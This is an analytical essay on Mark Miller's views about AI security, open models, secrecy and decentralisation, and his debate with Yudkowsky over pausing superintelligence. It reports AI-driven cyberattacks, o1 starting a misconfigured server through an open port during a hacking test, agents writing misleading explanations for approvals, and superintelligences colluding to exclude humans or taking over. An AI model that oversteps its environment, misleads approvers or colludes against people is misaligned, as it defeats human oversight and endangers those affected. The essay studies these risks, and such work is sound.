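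Miller's prediction about automated hacking has held up well. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a clear increase in such attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. This supports Miller's complaint about incentives better than his claim that the software is beyond repair, because remedies exist and many organisations have not applied them.

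Defenders are using AI too. The NCSC's head said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). In an August open letter, AI companies and others argued that defenders have a limited time to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

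A patch can also show attackers the flaw it fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Faster patching shortens the dangerous period but does not remove it. A program with no flaws avoids the problem, so the experiment is one of the better recent arguments for Miller's approach.

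KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test yet, even though it contained no deliberately planted flaw. In December, after this test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to patch their systems within hours and expose less of them to the internet.

### How long secrecy lasts

Miller used part of the 2024 chat to "pick a fight" with the previous day's speakers, who wanted to stop AI models from giving out dangerous information. He argued that coming up with some dangerous ideas takes only the ability to solve problems. Open models also have that ability and are not covered by most of the controls those speakers proposed, so somebody will eventually get such an idea from one. He said secrecy can help for a very short time, but any lasting solution has to work when the information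 is public.

Recent measurements support the part about open models. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Safety training doesn't help much either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation in which the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it received. Governments seem to be starting to agree. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can keep AI hacking skills away from malicious users.

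Half a year can still be very useful to a defender who knows what to fix. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods for attacking cryptography and plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, less than seven months after their statement. That is about as long as the open models' lag. The comparison is rough, because unreleased models found the weaknesses and most organisations will probably move more slowly than the two labs. Miller allowed for such secrecy but underestimated its value. The labs accept much of his reasoning, since they say that withholding legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

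His argument also has a limit, which he partly acknowledged by stressing information that depends "only on problem-solving ability". Passwords and the results of many laboratory experiments do not fit that description. An AI cannot simply reason its way to an unpublished measurement, for example. Keeping such things secret could be useful for much longer.

### Facts on the ground

Miller wants people who worry about AI to learn from the cypherpunks, programmers who campaigned for strong encryption from the late 1980s and through the 1990s. By his account, this small group with almost no money beat the whole US intelligence apparatus in the first "crypto wars". They did it by writing software, publishing it and getting large numbers of people to use it. His best-known example is HTTPS, the encryption for web pages that spread through the Netscape browser. Governments eventually faced "facts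 on the ground" that they had to live with. (Miller admitted that two later crypto wars were messier.)

He sees blockchain developers following the same strategy with systems that even a state cannot corrupt, and he wants others to follow it with open AI models. Widespread use would make the models hard for any central power to take away. It would also help produce the world he hopes for, in which many different minds coexist and none is in the majority.

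The strategy fits with d/acc (defensive or decentralised acceleration), which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed in his essay *My Techno-Optimism*. D/acc calls for speeding up technologies that favour defence and spread power. Miller called the essay wonderful and said that Foresight had pursued much the same mission since its founding. He also warned that trying to anticipate dangers may not help, because people's reactions sometimes make things worse, a caution that applies to his own proposals too.

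Open AI models fit d/acc's goal of decentralisation better than its goal of defence. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, but an AI model can find the same flaw in a hospital's systems for the security team or for an attacker. The NCSC's cases show that attackers know this.

Technology already in wide use is also hard to change when it turns out to be a mistake. RSA, one of the cypherpunks' successes, spread so widely that replacing it is now an enormous job. Engineers can still replace it, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

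Miller was also a panellist at a March 2025 session called "Decentralized AI: Beneficial Scenarios". The event's speaker page, *Mark S. Miller*, lists the session's topics as open source, decentralised training, an economy of AI agents and the balance between offence and defence. Another panellist, Max Langenkamp, came from SecureDNA, which screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

### Alignment in the small

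Even a perfectly secure computer will carry out a harmful instruction if its owner approves it. Foresight's Norm Hardy Prize rewards work on this problem. Miller called the problem "an alignment problem in the small". He said engineers know how to make systems secure in their dealings with each other, but don't yet know how to help a person understand what an approval will lead to.

Suppose a digital wallet shows its owner a long string of code and a button marked "approve". The owner presses the button, expecting to buy a picture, and gives a stranger control of all the money in the wallet. The encryption works and the smart contract does exactly what its code specifies, so a proof like seL4's would not catch the problem.

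By contrast, Miller does not believe "at all" in "alignment in the large", the attempt to write down what is good for all humanity. The smaller problem is certainly more tractable, but AI agents may make it harder, because an agent that requests permission can also write the explanation its user reads. A person who has to approve hundreds of actions a day will probably stop reading the explanations. The prize will help with capable agents only if its winners find explanations that stay reliable when the agent has a reason to mislead.

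### Pathogens and other physical dangers

Miller's confidence in defenders does not extend to the physical world, where he said in the 2024 chat that the balance of attack and defence is "much more tricky" to work out. He added that when attackers have the advantage, the only ways to overcome some dangers are themselves very unpleasant, but he did not say what they are. The difficulty had already come up at the seminar, when someone asked whether the internet is inherently non-violent. The answer was that connected devices could cause physical harm, so the claim works only as an approximation for the digital world.

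Biology is the most serious case. Engineers can't replace the human immune system as they can a badly designed kernel. An attacker needs to release a contagious pathogen only once, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and distribute the vaccine to billions of people. If an open model could show someone how to make such a pathogen, society might not withstand the model's publication. Miller's principle would then describe a goal but give little guidance about what to publish before people reach it.

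His best reply would be that making a pathogen from a design also takes materials, equipment and skill, and that society can control some of these without keeping any ideas secret, for example by screening DNA orders. Better air filtration and early detection of outbreaks would protect people even if the screening failed. All of these measures are in the spirit of d/acc. But screening works only if nearly every supplier takes part. A supplier that skips the checks to save money endangers people who never agreed to deal with it, and if it refuses to join, somebody will have to force it to.

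## Why does Miller oppose a pause, and how does Yudkowsky answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks advanced AI is an extreme case of a danger that people can escape only if everyone takes part, willingly or not. He wants an international treaty that bans anyone from building superintelligence. Miller answers that such a pause would make a singleton more likely. A singleton is a single agent or authority with lasting control over the whole world, and it is Miller's greatest fear.

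Miller and Yudkowsky's four-hour debate, *ASI Risks* (artificial superintelligence), was online by 5 September 2025. There seems to be no transcript, only a description and chapter list from Foresight Institute. These give the topics and the two conclusions, so most of the reasoning below comes from what each man has written elsewhere. The chapter on delaying superintelligence lasts less than four minutes, while two chapters on coalitions and whether people would belong to them take more than half an hour. This is a sensible use of the time because the value of a pause depends on what would happen without one.

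Miller and Yudkowsky agree more than their long argument suggests. Yudkowsky once said that even an AI restricted to set tasks would be "insanely difficult" to get right. In 2017, Peterson and colleagues, including Miller, quoted this and agreed.

### Kasparov against the world

One chapter of the debate is about a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat a team of internet users, open to anyone, that voted on each move. Yudkowsky has used the game as evidence that a crowd's thinking power does not grow in proportion to its size. He later admitted that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum, which weakens the evidence.

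Chess also suits crowds badly, because they can't divide a single move among specialists. Peterson and colleagues preferred a test that Miller and Drexler proposed in 1988, in which a tester puts something in a box, passes problems and rewards through a window, and sees how many kinds of problem it solves. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy. A person can do much more, and an industrial civilization far more still. By this measure, the world outperforms Kasparov on almost every kind of problem except chess.

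But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require an AI to beat civilization at everything. Peterson and colleagues conceded that institutions are limited to human speed on work that cannot be split up, and outmanoeuvring an opponent may be such work. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed that people on all sides write down how much intelligence they expect an AI to gain from each round of improving itself. If those gains are large, civilization's head start could disappear quickly.

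Yudkowsky also argues from an AI's ability to copy itself. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the same month that the debate was released as a podcast. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think that even an AI about as clever as a human genius would defeat humanity. It could copy itself almost at once, whereas a human takes twenty years to become an adult, and all the copies could work day and night towards one goal, as a kind of civilization without conflicting interests.

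The results from teams of identical agents in the sepsis experiment suggest that present systems fall well short of this, but they are weak evidence about what future copies could do.

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* asks whether the ways people control groups depend on limiting how well the group performs, or whether some keep working as the group gets smarter. The comparison with institutions is most useful for this question. A proof like seL4's would keep working, but audits and elections probably would not, since a clever enough subject can deceive auditors and voters.

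### Programs that read each other's code

Miller wants a world with many superintelligences, none of them dominant. Yudkowsky expects that twenty superintelligences would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, partly because people could not reason reliably about their code. Foresight's page for the debate links to a result that shows how this might happen. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that can read each other's code before they act. Yudkowsky was one of the paper's six authors.

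In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 2, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the cooperator scores 0. Defecting gives a player a higher score whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each in a single round. In the new version, each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing.

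An older solution was a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Having each program simulate the other also fails, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end.

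FairBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues analysed, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, though it seems that they could just as easily both defect, each waiting for the other. Let *A* be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* the statement "the second FairBot cooperates".

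1. If a proof of *A* exists, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so *B* is true.
2. If a proof of *B* exists, the first FairBot finds it and cooperates, so *A* is true.
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would contain a proof of each. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a formal system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P* itself. Here *P* is "*A* and *B*", so the system proves that both cooperate.

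Each FairBot then finds the proof and cooperates. The two programs can be written in different languages, and nobody can cheat a FairBot as long as the axioms it uses are sound. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the pair as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, since defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Their improved version, PrudentBot, makes a second check. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. (This check needs slightly stronger axioms, because it involves showing that a certain proof does not exist.)

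| Opponent | What FairBot does | What PrudentBot does |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Defects |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Both programs would defect against a person, because nobody can hand over a human brain as source code and so neither program could prove that the person will cooperate. Even someone whose good behaviour was certain would lose to PrudentBot if they could not tell it from DefectBot, because they would cooperate with both, as CooperateBot does.

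Barasz and colleagues defend this harsh treatment with a joke about the common cold. A cold virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, but it reliably doesn't. It is in effect cooperating, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends. They add that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour. The worry is that a superintelligence would see people much as people see the ordinary virus.

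However, the theorem does not predict that real AIs will cooperate. When Barasz and colleagues asked whether intelligent agents would really cooperate in this way, they answered "no, not yet". Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long searches, though the 2016 paper extends the result to agents with limited computing power. Today's AI models also fit the theorem poorly, because a rival AI would have to make sense of a model's billions of internal numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress that companies grow these models instead of designing them, and that engineers cannot predict a model's behaviour from those numbers. Yudkowsky's best reply is probably that a superintelligence could write a small, readable program to make deals on its behalf.

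People could do that as well. In the AI chapter of *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson imagine Alice and Bob giving their AI agents instructions that both can inspect. Alice's agent will send her work as soon as Bob's arrives, and Bob's agent will send his within an hour of receiving hers. Taken literally, the example fails because each agent waits for the other. FairBot's method would fix this, since each agent would need only a proof that the other will deliver, not the delivery itself. Nobody has to read Alice's or Bob's mind, as long as the programs holding the goods are readable. This works for money or data, but it would not let humanity promise, for example, never to switch an AI off.

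The theorem also covers only two players. Barasz and colleagues list coalitions as an open problem and give the example of three agents who lose a prize unless a majority agrees on how to divide it. If the prize is 100 and A and B agree to take 50 each, C can offer A 60 to change sides. B can then offer C 50, more than the 40 C would have kept, and so on. Rival AIs might therefore bid for human support, but only if that support could change who wins.

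The mathematics also doesn't require a coalition to leave people out. A program can reward or punish others for any feature of their code, so somebody could write one that cooperates only with programs that provably treat people well. If enough early AIs followed this rule, later ones would have a reason to follow it too. But somebody would have to build the rule into the early AIs and make it last, which is the alignment problem that Miller wanted to avoid.

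### What people could still sell

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson hope that AIs might prefer to trade with people even if they could leave them out. Their reason is comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by specialising and buying the rest from others.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 10 designs or do 10 checks, while a person can make 1 design or do 4 checks. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one design for each check it does, while the person gives up only a quarter of a design. Both therefore gain if the AI trades the person half a design for each check. The person does 4 checks and gets 2 designs, twice what they could make alone. If an AI that needs 4 checks does them itself, they take 40 percent of its hour and it finishes with 6 designs. If it trades for them, it makes 10 designs, gives the person 2 and keeps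 8.

Now suppose that food, housing and energy for that hour cost 3 designs. The person gains from trade but still cannot live on it. At the highest price the AI would pay, one design per check, the person would earn 4 and survive. At the lowest price the person would accept, a quarter of a design, they would earn 1. With billions of people offering checks, the price could easily settle near the bottom of that range. Econlib makes the general point that comparative advantage shows that two parties benefit from trade but not how they share the benefit.

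More productive AIs could make matters worse by bidding up the price of land and energy. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which comparative advantage did not save from the glue factory once cars arrived. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that a horse could still pull a cart, but its work was no longer worth the cost of keeping it.

The argument also holds only if the AI respects property. Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than being left alone, but a strong agent can also steal, as Europeans did when they took land from Native Americans they traded with. In the example, the AI gains 2 designs an hour from trade. If the person lives on land that would bring the AI 5 designs an hour, the AI gains more by taking the land than by trading, as long as the theft uses up fewer than 3 of those designs.

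In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that a superintelligence collecting all the Sun's light would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, and notes that Arnault says no. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks people are safe because a superintelligence would lose so little by sparing them. But when the loss is that small, even a slight concern for people, or a slight risk in fighting them, would be enough reason to spare them.

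Miller had already co-written a better answer in the 2017 paper. Peterson and colleagues expected AGI to leave human skills with little or no economic value, so they wanted people to own capital. They adopted Drexler's idea of an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources in space. Trusts would hold most of each share and release it gradually, so that inexperienced owners could not lose everything at once. If a share paid 1 design an hour, the person in the example could cover the cost of living. This income would not depend on demand for human labour, but it would still depend on property rights, because a title to an asteroid is worth nothing if the AIs mining it ignore the title.

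### A race, a treaty or a first strike

Foresight's description gives Miller's conclusion about a pause but not his reasoning, though his other work suggests what it might be. A ban has to cover everyone who could build what it forbids, so some authority must be able to inspect the world's data centres and shut down any that break the rules. An authority with that much reach would be well placed to become a singleton itself. A ban also stops only those who obey it. At the moment no developer is very far ahead, and open models follow close behind. A government that cheated throughout a five-year pause might emerge years ahead, with no rival strong enough to check it.

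*Gaming the Future* adds a danger that begins before anyone takes over. If one power believes that another will soon be able to control the world, it has a reason to attack first. The three authors call this first-strike instability. It can arise even if a takeover is impossible, as long as enough people with missiles believe one is possible. If a government puts the harm from a war at 30 and the harm from permanent subjection at 100, it has a reason to attack once it thinks the chance of a takeover is above 30 percent. Its rival can do the same calculation, and so has a reason to attack even sooner.

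This is most clearly an argument against a race, because each advance by the leader gives everyone else more reason to attack. It is also an argument against a treaty that nobody can verify, since a government that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the worst. Good inspections would lower the risk by showing each side that the other is not close, but they could not remove it. Discovering a violation would bring the danger back at once, and Yudkowsky accepts that states should be ready to bomb an illegal data centre.

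Miller's preferred path, in which many AIs improve gradually, has less of this problem as long as nobody expects anyone to get far ahead. But in 2017 Peterson and colleagues agreed with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff was more likely than a gradual one. They argued that people who could control the first powerful AI well enough to give it good goals could instead use that control to spread the technology among many owners.

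Yudkowsky denies that they would have such control. According to AI Frontiers, he and Soares argue that training rewards what a model does without determining what it wants. Evolution, for example, rewarded human ancestors for finding energy-rich food, but their descendants, who like sweet things, invented sucralose, which has no calories. The book describes a hacking test as an early sign of AI persistence. When OpenAI's o1 discovered that the programmers had failed to start one of the servers, it found an open port, started the server itself and finished the task. On this view, nobody wins the race, because whoever builds a superintelligence loses control of it. Distributing copies would not help much if they all had the same unwanted goal.

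If governments came to believe this, a treaty would be less like the coercion Miller fears. Each would sign because it expected to die otherwise, which meets his test for voluntary cooperation. But some governments may not believe it, and the treaty would have to bind them too.

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Cold War and the protection of the ozone layer as evidence that humanity can restrain itself. MIRI has continued to campaign, and its head, Malo Bourgon, discussed a possible agreement in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). Peterson and colleagues partly credited non-proliferation treaties with inspections for the absence of nuclear war since 1945. The inspectors never became a world government, which is evidence against the idea that enforcing a ban must lead to a singleton.

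Yet India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The world survived those failures, but Yudkowsky himself says it would not survive one with superintelligence, so his treaty would have to work much better than the nuclear one has.

A pause might also be harder to verify. Peterson and colleagues noted that nuclear weapons programmes are large enough for satellites to provide useful evidence, while catching a small biological weapons laboratory would take something close to a surveillance state. AI is somewhere between the two. A huge data centre is easy to find, but Yudkowsky himself has pointed out that suitable chips are everywhere and that algorithms keep improving, so a cheat would need less hardware each year. He doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, and would use the pause to try to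 make people more intelligent. The pause would therefore have to be long, and inspections would have to become more intrusive as the hardware needed to cheat shrank.

Miller's own work offers a way to limit the inspectors' power. The 2017 paper describes automatic monitors that reveal nothing to humans unless they detect something on an agreed list. The US National Security Agency tried a similar idea with ThinThread, which kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it just before the 11 September 2001 attacks and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked those protections. The example shows that less intrusive monitoring is possible, but it also illustrates why Miller doubts governments would stick to it.

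Miller's side has no easy solution to the first-strike problem either. Peterson and colleagues proposed that rival powers openly design a shared defence against future nanotechnology weapons and all switch it on at the same moment. They worried that one side might finish early and attack, and wrote that they saw "no simple answer". Rivals would have to inspect each other's work and trust what they found, which is most of what Yudkowsky's treaty would require.
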